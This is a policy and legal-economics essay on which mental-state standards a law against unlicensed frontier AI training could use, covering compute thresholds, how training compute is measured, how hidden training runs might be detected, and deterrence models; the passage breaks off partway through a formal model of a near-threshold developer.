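# Strict liability, knowledge or willfulness: how mental-state rules for unlicensed AI training would deter

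## The offense, the threshold and the possible mental states

An AI licensing offense would make it a crime to train a large AI model without the government's permission. These proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Supporters worry that such a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its developer's control, and they want an official to review the developer's precautions before the model exists.

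A law against unlicensed AI training must specify what the accused had to know, which criminal lawyers call the mental-state requirement, or mens rea. One company might deliberately train without a license, while another might do so because of an arithmetic error. A legislature can punish both companies or only the first. That choice determines who goes to prison, and it also affects how carefully companies measure beforehand, how large a model they are willing to plan, and perhaps which country they train it in.

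### Training compute as a legal trigger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The totals are so large that laws state them as powers of ten. Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second. A cluster like that would take about six months to reach 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in American bills. At $3 per chip-hour, the chips alone would cost about $200 million.

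A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. In a licensing law, that duty is to hold a license. Legislators care about danger, but nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities before it is trained, and a rule about permission to train needs a trigger that works earlier. Compute can serve as that trigger because developers have to reserve chips, so they have an estimate of the total before training begins, and models trained with more compute can generally do more. The threshold also exempts almost everyone, since few organizations can spend $200 million on one training run.

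The compute threshold is still a proxy for catastrophic risk. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress from Representative Jay Obernolte that has not become law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. It directs a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to review that figure at least every two years so that it covers only developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. The official must take account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same abilities with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold, yet the bill lets the official only raise it. This limit gives developers some protection, because no revision could make a lawful training run unlawful partway through.

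Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must count toward the threshold the computing operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) or other substantial modification. A model can therefore cross the threshold months after its developer finished the main run. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill of July 2026, uses cost instead of a count of operations. It covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at current market prices, so the amount of computing needed to reach its threshold changes with the price of chips.

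The offense consists of an act, training a model, and two circumstances that make the act a crime: the training compute exceeds the threshold, and the developer holds no license. A developer nearly always knows that it is training a model and whether it has a license, but it may well be wrong about the amount of compute. The mental-state requirement therefore matters most for the compute element.

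### One run under five rules

Suppose an unlicensed laboratory is subject to a licensing threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that a planned training run will use 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 5% under the threshold, and goes ahead. The run actually uses 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, 5% over. On the 16,000-chip cluster described above, the difference between the estimated and actual totals is 18 days of computing. This laboratory is a near-threshold developer, meaning one that intends to obey the law but plans a run close enough to the threshold to cross it by error. Whether it is guilty depends on the mental state the offense requires.

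Strict liability means guilt without proof of any mental state about the fact that made the act illegal. The prosecutor only has to show that the total exceeded 10^26 and that the laboratory had no license. The laboratory is guilty even if it believed it was under the threshold or hired outside auditors to check. Its care might persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges, or a judge to give a lighter sentence, but the laboratory cannot count on either.

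Under a negligence rule, the laboratory could be convicted if it failed to notice a serious and unjustified risk of crossing the threshold that a reasonable person would have noticed. The Model Penal Code, a template published by the American Law Institute in 1962 that many US states have drawn on, requires a gross deviation from ordinary care, so a small slip would not be enough. If the laboratory logged its chips' work by the best available method, and a fault that no competent engineer would have caught corrupted the log, it would not be guilty. If it instead copied the total from its planning spreadsheet and never compared the plan with what the chips did, a jury could convict it, even though no one there had thought about the risk of crossing the threshold.

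Recklessness requires that the accused went ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk that the forbidden fact was present, here a total above 10^26. Liability then depends heavily on what the laboratory knew about its own errors. If an engineer had written to the managers that their estimates were accurate only to within 10%, a margin of 5% looks reckless. The same run with the same margin may be no crime if nobody had ever worked out how accurate the estimates were. A laboratory that studies its own uncertainty therefore creates evidence against itself, which is awkward for a rule meant to encourage care.

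Knowledge is a much higher standard. The accused must have been practically certain of the fact that makes the conduct an offense, and this laboratory believed the opposite. It would be acquitted even if it had privately estimated a one-in-three chance of crossing the threshold. Courts may, however, treat willful blindness, which is deliberately avoiding knowledge of a fact, as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law, the US Supreme Court required that the accused believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A laboratory would meet both conditions if it switched off its logging because it feared the total, but probably not if it had never bought good logging.

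In most US regulatory crimes, willfulness means acting while knowing that the conduct is unlawful. The laboratory thought its run was under the threshold and therefore lawful, so it is innocent under this rule too.

A deliberate violator, who knows that a license is required and trains without it, is guilty under all five rules. The choice of rule still matters a great deal in court, because the prosecutor may have to prove what the accused was thinking, and a deliberate violator who exceeded the threshold by 5% will claim to be an honest laboratory that miscounted. Strict liability removes that defense, but it also convicts honest laboratories that did miscount.

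When the developer is a company, courts must also decide whose knowledge counts. One team may know the compute for the main run, another may know how much reinforcement learning added, and the executive who approved both may know neither figure. US federal law generally holds a company responsible for what its employees knew and did in the course of their work. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court went further and let a jury add together what different employees knew. Lawyers still dispute that idea. Applied to a training run, it could mean that a company is legally treated as knowing the total compute even if no employee had calculated it.

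### Ignorance of the fact and ignorance of the law

The laboratory in the example made a mistake of fact about how much compute it had used. A second laboratory might correctly measure its run at 1.05 × 10^26 but not know that the law required a license, or think that the requirement applied only to models for sale. That is ignorance of the law, which is generally no excuse. The second laboratory would be guilty under strict liability, and also under a knowledge rule because it knew all the relevant facts. It might avoid conviction only if the offense required willfulness.

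Two Supreme Court cases about guns show how American courts keep these mistakes apart. In *Staples v. United States* (1994) the accused owned a rifle that somebody had modified to fire automatically, which made it a weapon he had to register. The offense carried up to ten years in prison. The Court held that the government had to prove he knew about the features that brought the gun under the statute. He did not need to know that the statute required registration. *Bryan v. United States* (1998) concerned a man who sold guns without a federal license, under a law that punished only willful violations. He had used other people to buy the guns and had promised to file off the serial numbers. The Court upheld his conviction because he knew that he was breaking the law, though nobody had shown that he knew of the licensing requirement in particular. (In tax cases the Court asks for more, namely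 knowledge of the specific legal duty.)

Applied to AI, *Bryan* suggests that a willfulness rule protects violators less than it seems to. A company that disguised its chip purchases and split its training run among shell companies could hardly claim it thought it was acting lawfully, and a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone there had read the licensing statute.

Some mistakes fall between the two kinds. Suppose the laboratory spends 9.5 × 10^25 operations on its main run and another 10^25 on reinforcement learning, but leaves out the second figure because it thinks the law covers only the main run. As before, it believes it is 5% under the line. This time its numbers are all correct, but it is wrong about what the statute requires developers to count. A court would probably call that a mistake of law, so a knowledge rule would convict the laboratory and a willfulness rule would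 not. If a logging fault had hidden the same 10^25 operations, the laboratory would not have been convicted under the knowledge rule either. A knowledge rule therefore protects developers much less than it appears to if the drafter leaves the counting method vague.

### What drafters have written so far

No enacted law appears to make it a crime to train a model without a license. The laws in force that use a compute threshold rely on fines. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it doesn't need a license. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that broke the rules "intentionally or negligently", so a provider that crossed the threshold by mistake despite taking reasonable care would have to notify the Commission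 but would not be fined. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, imposes publication and reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and enforces them with civil penalties.

The bill that comes closest to a licensing crime is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from it. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar describe prison terms of up to 20 years for people who violate or circumvent the bill's pauses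 and prohibitions, and forced dissolution, a "corporate death penalty", for companies. They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons but mention no mental state.

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, reported that the criminal penalties reach reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Schlangen is a critic of the bill, but this is a claim about its text. The bill's main prohibition applies regardless of compute and covers superintelligence and any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Schlangen points out that the sponsors have said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. A developer can miscount its operations without suspecting anything, but it will find it hard to deny recklessness by claiming it never saw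 the risk when two members of Congress have publicly described its product as having a forbidden trait.

The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, keeps the threshold out of the criminal law. The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Its only crime is willfully violating such an order, or willfully directing, inducing or procuring a violation. An order must name the developer and the model and describe the restrictions, and it takes effect when the government serves it on the developer. After that, hardly anyone could plead ignorance of the facts or the law. The laboratory that miscounted by 10% would not commit this offense unless it willfully violated an order that named it.

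The same bill does contain a weak duty to register before training. Large frontier developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, may not develop a frontier model without filing a statement of who owns them and how to reach them. They do not need approval. The penalty is $10,000 a day, and the bill specifies no mental state for it. That is $3.65 million a year, or about 1% of the average annual AI spending of a company at the $1 billion threshold.

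Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, covers deployment, not training. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, the bill would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with a federal testing program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the responsible secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a detailed recommendation for a permanent framework. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, offered Congress model laws in 2024 and 2025 built around permits for advanced AI, which are closer to licensing than anything in Hawley's bill.

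| Text | Trigger | Mental state | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill, 2026) | Superintelligence or any of six listed traits; pause on systems of 10^25 operations or more | Recklessness is enough, according to Reason | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders (bill, 2026) | Breach of an order about a model above 10^26 operations | Willfulness for the crime; none named for the civil penalty | Crime: up to 10 years and $1 million per violation. Civil: up to $10 million per violation per day |
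| FRONTIER Act, registration (bill, 2026) | Large developer of a model above 10^26 operations with no statement on file | None named | Civil: $10,000 a day |
| S. 2938 (bill, 2025) | Deploying a system above 10^26 operations outside the testing program | None named | At least $1 million a day |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 (in force) | Breach of duties on general-purpose models, with added duties above 10^25 FLOP | Intention or negligence | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

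The entries marked "None named" amount to strict liability for civil penalties, because the government can usually collect a civil penalty without proving a mental state when the clause doesn't mention one. When a criminal statute doesn't mention one, American courts presume that the crime requires some guilty knowledge unless the legislature clearly decided otherwise. In *Staples*, the Supreme Court treated the long prison term as a further reason to presume it. A legislature that wanted strict liability with prison for unlicensed training would therefore have to write it explicitly. None of the texts in the table does this, and those that include prison require recklessness or willfulness.

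The table records what drafters chose, but that pattern is not evidence about deterrence. Drafters weigh fairness, votes and the risk of losing in court, and no developer has yet had to make a decision under the threat of one of these criminal penalties.

### Two predictions about strict liability

Supporters and opponents of strict liability expect it to do quite different things to the near-threshold laboratory.

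Supporters of strict liability predict that it would make developers measure their training runs carefully. If crossing the threshold is a crime whatever the developer believed, not knowing a run's total is no defense. A developer would therefore have reason to improve its logging, keep a running count and stop a run that came too close to the threshold, or else to apply for a license. A knowledge rule gives it no such reason and may even reward it for not measuring. The prediction assumes that care reduces error and that developers who would rather not measure so precisely can get a license at a tolerable price.

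Opponents predict that strict liability would discourage lawful research. If even a careful laboratory can cross the threshold by accident, it can rule out prison only by staying well below the threshold. The laboratory would plan for perhaps 8 × 10^25 operations where the law allows 10^26, drop the project, or move it abroad. All the work it gave up would have been legal. Economists call this over-deterrence, which means discouraging acts whose benefit to society exceeds their expected harm. Prison makes it more likely, because a company can pay a fine out of revenue but an executive has to serve the sentence in person. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, where a run costs $200 million, the rule would discourage only a few rich companies. At 10^25, a run would cost $20 million, so the rule would affect many more organizations.

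Both predictions can come true, since a laboratory that fears liability might measure its compute more accurately and also stay further below the threshold. The balance between these responses matters, and it depends first on how accurately the laboratory can estimate its compute. If the true total never exceeds the estimate by more than 1%, the laboratory can plan to use up to 99% of the threshold. If the true total could exceed the estimate by as much as 30%, the laboratory would have to give up nearly a quarter of the compute that the law allows.

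## How well training compute can be measured and unlicensed runs detected

A developer can count training compute from the model's design or from the chips that trained it. The European Commission (2025) gives a formula for each method in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, which explain when the AI Act's thresholds apply.

### Counting from the design and from the chips

The design method needs two numbers. Parameters are the adjustable values inside a model that training sets, and tokens are the words or pieces of words the model trains on. For each token, a language model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. For a dense model, which uses all of its parameters on every token, this gives:

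training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many large models use only some of their parameters on any one token. For those, only the active parameters go into the formula.

The hardware method needs four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, typically between 20% and 60% for language models.

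Suppose the laboratory that plans a run of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 5% below a threshold of 10^26, trains a dense model with 800 billion parameters on 19.8 trillion tokens. The design method gives 6 × (8 × 10^11) × (1.98 × 10^13), or about 9.5 × 10^25. The laboratory has 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and expects 40% utilization for 174 days, or 1.5 × 10^7 seconds. The hardware method gives 16,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (1.5 × 10^7), which is also about 9.5 × 10^25.

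The two results agree because the laboratory calculated the 174 days from the design. Suppose hardware faults then stretch the run to 190 days. If the laboratory keeps 40% utilization in the hardware formula, the total rises to 1.04 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The design total stays at 9.5 × 10^25, because the model has the same parameters and saw the same tokens. The design total is right, because the chips stood idle for 16 days while engineers replaced parts, which lowered average utilization to about 37%.

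The design formula can also be wrong because it leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares the tokens in a passage with one another. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, while a fuller calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. A correction of that size would put the laboratory's run over the threshold even without any hardware faults.

The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, calls the design method more precise. It accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. That tolerance seems reasonable for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but this laboratory's entire margin is 5%.

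Using the wrong peak speed can also distort an estimate of training compute. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia's headline figure is twice as high again because Nvidia assumes that the chip can skip some of the work. A developer that copied the wrong line from the data sheet would get an estimate that was off by a factor of two or four. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a developer that switches to 8-bit numbers can reach a threshold in about half the time.

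Outsiders have to guess more of these inputs. For one model whose documentation gave only the chip type and 370,000 chip-hours, the Commission assumed 50% utilization. If it had assumed 40%, its estimate would have been a fifth lower. For 23 models whose developers disclosed enough to apply both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

A developer with its own logs should be able to count compute far more accurately, although nobody seems to have published an audit of a developer's internal count. For a single run with good records, a reasonable guess is an error of a few percent before the run and perhaps 1% afterward.

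### Which operations count

Developers may find it harder to decide which operations belong in the total. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. By 2025, the compute used for reasoning training, which applies reinforcement learning to improve a model's problem-solving, was growing about tenfold every three to five months.

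The European Commission tells providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and lists exceptions. The FRONTIER Act defines the total in one sentence.

| Compute used for | FRONTIER Act | European Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, including discarded samples |
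| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Testing the finished model | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Not mentioned | Need not count |

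Whether a laboratory crosses the threshold can depend on how a rule treats synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. According to Epoch AI, generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model, which it calls a relatively extreme case. If the laboratory in the example did the same, it would use another 2.4 × 10^25 operations. If it kept only a tenth of the samples and counted only those, its total would be 9.7 × 10^25, just under the threshold. Under the Commission's rule, the discarded samples count too, which makes the total 1.19 × 10^26. The FRONTIER Act's definition leaves it unclear whether any of this compute belongs to the "original training run".

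Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the short design formula. The model first generates many attempts at a problem, at about two operations per parameter per token, and then trains on some or all of them at about six. A developer that logs only the tokens it trained on will miss the attempts it discarded. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model, but its list of exceptions doesn't cover the compute used to run one.

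A failed run could be a separate experiment that the developer abandons, or a stretch of the main run lost in a crash, after which training restarts from a saved copy. The Forum leaves out discarded branches. Under the Commission's general rule, the lost stretch probably wouldn't count either, because it contributed nothing to the final model. Under the bill's wording, a prosecutor could argue that it was still part of the original run.

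Repeated calculations raise a similar problem. To save memory, developers often recalculate intermediate results instead of storing them, which can add up to a third to the operations the chips perform. The chips' counters could then show nearly 1.3 × 10^26 operations for a run that would count as 9.5 × 10^25 under the Commission's rules.

A "substantial modification" also counts toward the total. The bill defines this as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature or the release of its weights (the file of its parameters), which is an odd basis for counting training operations. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to set criteria. Until then, even a developer with complete logs might not know which operations to count.

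Compute is harder to measure for a company that builds on someone else's model. The Commission counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that go into a new model, and the bill's wording seems to include it too. The company might have used only a thousandth of the total itself and have no way to learn the rest. If the original developer published nothing, the company would have to rely on an outsider's estimate, with the uncertainty described above.

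### The 30% margin and the cost of care

The European Commission lets providers estimate training compute by any method that, in their best judgment, is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. It allows this margin because exact figures can be hard to get, for example before training ends. Providers must document their assumptions and the uncertainties. A provider that reports 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25, could therefore have used as much as 1.24 × 10^25 without breaching the accuracy standard.

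The 30% figure is a policy choice about acceptable estimates. The Commission did not derive it from the errors developers make, so economists shouldn't treat it as a measured error rate. The guidelines don't exempt AI models up to 30% over the threshold, and the FRONTIER Act's definition contains no error margin.

No published figure seems to exist for the cost of careful accounting, so these estimates are guesses. A light effort might take two engineers half a year and cost about $500,000. A heavy one, with five engineers for a year and an outside audit, might cost $4 million. That range is 0.25% to 2% of the $200 million chip bill for a run of 10^26 FLOP. It would be 2.5% to 20% of the cost of a $20 million run near 10^25 FLOP, though a smaller run should also be simpler to track.

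Most of the data already exist, because a developer tracks chip-hours to pay its bills and token counts to manage the run. The extra work is tracing synthetic data and reinforcement learning across teams, and pausing the run to check. At $3 per chip-hour, pausing a 16,000-chip cluster costs about $1.15 million a day, so a four-day pause would cost more than the whole heavy accounting effort.

### What outsiders can discover

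Regulators today mostly depend on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to verify reported compute. Other sources of information exist, and they differ in what they reveal.

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a taxonomy of ways to enforce AI agreements, argue that this is feasible because so few companies make the chips. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced processors. Even without a registry, researchers have used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million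 unaccounted for, enough for about 60 clusters like the laboratory's. That last number is a rough guess. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show what it is computing.

The billing records of cloud companies, which rent out chips, already show how many chips each customer used, of what type, and for how many hours. Ansari rates this source as usable now. The records don't cover chips that a developer owns and runs itself. Software that sorts cloud workloads into AI training and other work has reached 95% accuracy, but only with cooperative users.

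Regulators could also monitor electricity use. In April 2026 Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reported one that October. Training alternates between heavy calculation and communication among chips roughly once a second, and a meter outside the building can pick up that pattern. In simulated power data, the paper's method detected at least 96% of training runs that operators did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute readings. At that rate a regulator would get about three false alarms a day from each facility unless it combined the readings. Other machinery with a similar cycle can also set off the alarm. The method also can't show whether a training run's total compute has passed a licensing law's threshold.

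All of this helps most at a facility the regulator already knows about. For unknown facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten compare four sizes, measured in H100-equivalent chips. They put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 chips. That limit comes from one open-source analysis, which found every facility in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. The times in this table assume that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, as in the rest of the example.

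| Facility (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Can satellites identify it, if nobody is hiding it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3 days | 29 days | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 9.5 months | 8 years | Doubtful |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | 79 years | No |

A developer that wants to reach 10^26 within a year at one site needs about 8,000 of these chips, which puts it close to the satellite limit. For 10^25 it needs about 800, well below the limit. Lowering the threshold therefore covers more developers but makes violations harder to discover. More efficient chips will also make violations harder to discover, because a facility of a given size will do more computing.

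Koopmanschap and Barten add that even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out if someone is actively hiding it. Intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers, but nobody outside them can say by how much. Finding a data center also doesn't establish that a crime is happening there. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and most of what goes on inside them is lawful.

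Inspectors could look for smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, modeled how many random inspections a year the United States would need for a 95% chance of finding, within two years, at least one of the small undeclared sites used for a large training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP would require under 3,000 inspections a year, and a run of 10^25 FLOP about 24,000. Less favorable assumptions raised these figures to about 6,700 and 40,000. For comparison, US workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. The estimates assume that an inspector at the right site always finds the chips and that the government can use electricity records to choose where to look.

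BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, compared the electricity it sent out with the electricity its customers' meters recorded, and cut power theft by hidden cannabis farms by more than 80%. This experience offers some support for using electricity data to detect unlicensed AI training, but it is an imperfect guide because the growers were stealing power.

People who work on an unlicensed run may be the best source of information about it. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs engineers, technicians and managers, and any of them could report it. Scher and Thiergart rate human intelligence, which includes whistleblowers, leaks and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. They were judging whether governments could set up such programs. No one has measured how often an employee who knew of an unlicensed run would report it.

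### From a discovered run to a conviction

The economic models in the next section use a detection probability, d, which is the chance that a violation leads to conviction. The evidence above concerns only the first part of it. The authorities must discover the run, attribute it to a particular company or person, and prove the elements of the offense, including any mental state:

d = P(discovery) × P(attribution, given discovery) × P(proof, given attribution)

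Suppose, using invented numbers, that the authorities discover 80% of deliberate violations and attribute 90% of those to someone. If prosecutors can prove 90% of the attributed cases under strict liability, d is 65%. If they can prove only half of them under a knowledge rule, d falls to 36%, even with the same satellites, meters and inspectors. None of these sources estimates the probability of attribution or proof for an AI offense.

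The near-threshold laboratory's 16,000-chip cluster is large enough for a satellite to find, and its landlord or cloud company may know exactly how many hours it ran. But they don't know its utilization. At 20% utilization, the same chip-hours produce a third as many operations as at 60%, so no outsider could tell a total of 9.5 × 10^25 from one of 1.05 × 10^26. The evidence would have to come from the laboratory's own logs or from someone who had seen them. A deliberate violator far above the threshold is much easier to tell from a lawful developer, provided someone finds the facility.

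Tracing a training run to its developer depends on identity records. A satellite image or a power reading shows that a facility exists, but the owner of the building, the owner of the chips and the developer renting them may be three different companies. Cloud companies could supply much of the missing information by checking who their customers are, as banks do. Ansari considers such checks achievable in the near term and sees coordination among cloud companies as the main difficulty.

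Proving what the developer knew requires different evidence, mostly documents and testimony. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold. A customer that received a warning and carried on could hardly deny knowing of the risk. The written estimates the European Commission requires would also show what a provider believed its total compute was and how unsure it was. A whistleblower can help with all three steps, because an employee may know that the run took place, who ordered it and what the managers had heard about its size.

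## Economic models of deterrence under each mental state

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that would-be offenders weigh costs and benefits like anyone else, and offend when the gain exceeds the expected sanction, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Suppose an unlicensed training run would earn a developer $50 million and the chance of detection is 36%. Any penalty above $139 million would make the expected sanction larger than the gain. If the chance of detection is only 1%, the penalty has to exceed $5 billion.

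### Trading detection for severity

Because the expected sanction is a product, a government can offset a lower d with a larger penalty. *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law* (Posner, 1985) illustrates this with three fines that each produce an expected sanction of $1,000: $1,000 paid by every offender, $10,000 paid by one in ten, and $1 million paid by one in a thousand. Catching more offenders takes more police, prosecutors and judges, so if a large fine costs no more to collect than a small one, the cheapest policy is an enormous fine that the government almost never imposes. A government that would otherwise need 24,000 inspections a year to look for small hidden sites has an obvious reason to prefer fewer inspections and larger fines.

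The trade has limits, some of which Becker noted. A developer can't pay more than it owns. If a startup has $300 million and puts d at 10%, no fine can produce an expected sanction above $30 million, so a run worth $50 million still has a positive expected return. A developer that trains through a shell company with no assets has even less to fear from a fine.

Prison can deter people who cannot pay a fine, and as with fines, a government can prosecute fewer offenders and punish each one more severely. Posner points out that ten-year terms for 10% of offenders fill as many cells as five-year terms for 20%, with half as many prosecutions. But the extra years of a longer sentence come at the end, and people care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a ten-year term is about 6.1 times as bad as a one-year term, and a twenty-year term is only 8.5 times as bad. Raising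 the maximum from ten years to twenty, the figure in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would therefore strengthen the threat by about 40% while doubling the time a prisoner serves.

Very severe penalties also weaken marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit a smaller offense instead of a larger one. If a company that exceeds the threshold by 5% already faces the maximum sentence, it has no legal reason to stop before reaching ten times the threshold. A government can restore some of that incentive by searching harder for the worst offenders. In AI licensing, larger violations would be somewhat easier to detect even without extra searching, since larger training runs usually need larger and more visible facilities.

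Posner notes that offenders find very low probabilities hard to estimate. One developer may put d at 10% and another, facing the same inspectors, may put it at 100%, so the same penalty will affect them very differently.

### Penalties that price and penalties that forbid

Economists also disagree about how large the expected sanction should be. In Becker's view, the penalty works as a price that makes offenders bear the cost of the harm they do. If a violation causes $1 billion of harm and d is 50%, the penalty should be $2 billion, because the expected sanction then equals the harm. A developer that would gain $3 billion from the violation would go ahead, and on this view it should, since the gain exceeds the harm.

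Posner thinks most criminal penalties should be high enough to deter the crime entirely. In one example, a jewel is worth $1,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a thief. A penalty of $1,000 would cover the owner's loss, but the thief would still gain from stealing it. Assuming the thief is always caught, Posner would set the penalty at perhaps $11,000, so that anyone who wants the jewel has to buy it.

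*The Theory of Penalties and the Economics of Criminal Law* (Hylton, 2005) reconciles the two views by arguing that penalties should deter completely whenever it costs less to transact over a right than to enforce it, and otherwise may only make the offender pay for the harm. In a licensing system, the closest equivalent to such a transaction is applying for a license. If licenses are available at modest cost, a developer who trains in secret is avoiding an available transaction, and Hylton's rule supports a penalty high enough to deter secret training completely. That argument doesn't apply during a pause when nobody can get a license. A legislature would then need another reason to seek complete deterrence, such as a belief that the harm exceeds anything a developer could gain.

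A penalty severe enough to prevent a violation can also deter lawful conduct by people who fear breaking the law by accident. Posner writes that if the penalty for carelessly injuring someone with a car were death, people would drive too slowly or not at all. A penalty that stops deliberate violators may therefore lead a developer near the licensing threshold to abandon lawful work. A mental-state requirement is one way to threaten deliberate violators without threatening that developer.

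### Why prison calls for a mental-state test

Prison costs the state money and takes years from the prisoner, and unlike a fine, it raises no revenue. Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, therefore argued for reserving it for cases where the fine needed to deter would exceed the offender's assets. Shavell (1987), in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, added that courts should rarely impose such punishments. With perfect information they would never impose them, because the threat alone would deter everyone who could be deterred.

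A mental-state test helps courts identify people whom the threat of punishment could have deterred. *An Economic Analysis of Criminal Intent and Willful Blindness* (Parameswaran, 2021) summarizes a 1985 argument that people who don't know an act will do harm can't be deterred from it, so punishing them uses resources without any benefit.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, compare strict liability with a fault rule, which punishes a harmful act only if it did more harm than good. Fault in this sense is closer to negligence than to knowledge. Under strict liability, people whose gain outweighs the burden of the sentence still commit the act, and the state has to imprison them. Under the fault rule, a sentence whose burden matches the harm deters everyone whose act would do more harm than good, and everyone else can act without punishment, so nobody goes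 to prison. This result assumes that the authorities catch every offender and that courts never misjudge fault.

Judging fault also takes time and money. According to *Social Norms and Legal Design* (Deffains and Fluet, 2015), a fault rule is still better when the punishment is prison, as long as judging fault costs less than the punishment. If imprisoning an executive for five years costs society $5 million, including the burden on the executive, courts should be willing to spend up to $5 million per case on judging fault. A few months of lawyers and expert witnesses could plausibly cost less than that.

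Shavell's 1985 argument applies well to a developer that did not know it was near the threshold, perhaps because a logging fault hid 10^25 operations. It applies less well to a laboratory that planned to use 95% of the threshold and knew its estimates were rough. The threat of sanctions can change that laboratory's plans, but too large a threat can make it overly cautious.

### A model of the near-threshold developer

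Parameswaran models people who are unsure of the facts that would make their conduct a crime. Applied to licensing, the model describes a developer that gains b from a training run whether or not the run crosses the licensing threshold. The developer assigns probability q to crossing it. The developer is guilty, and faces penalty F, only if the run crosses the threshold and q was at least m, the minimum belief set by law.

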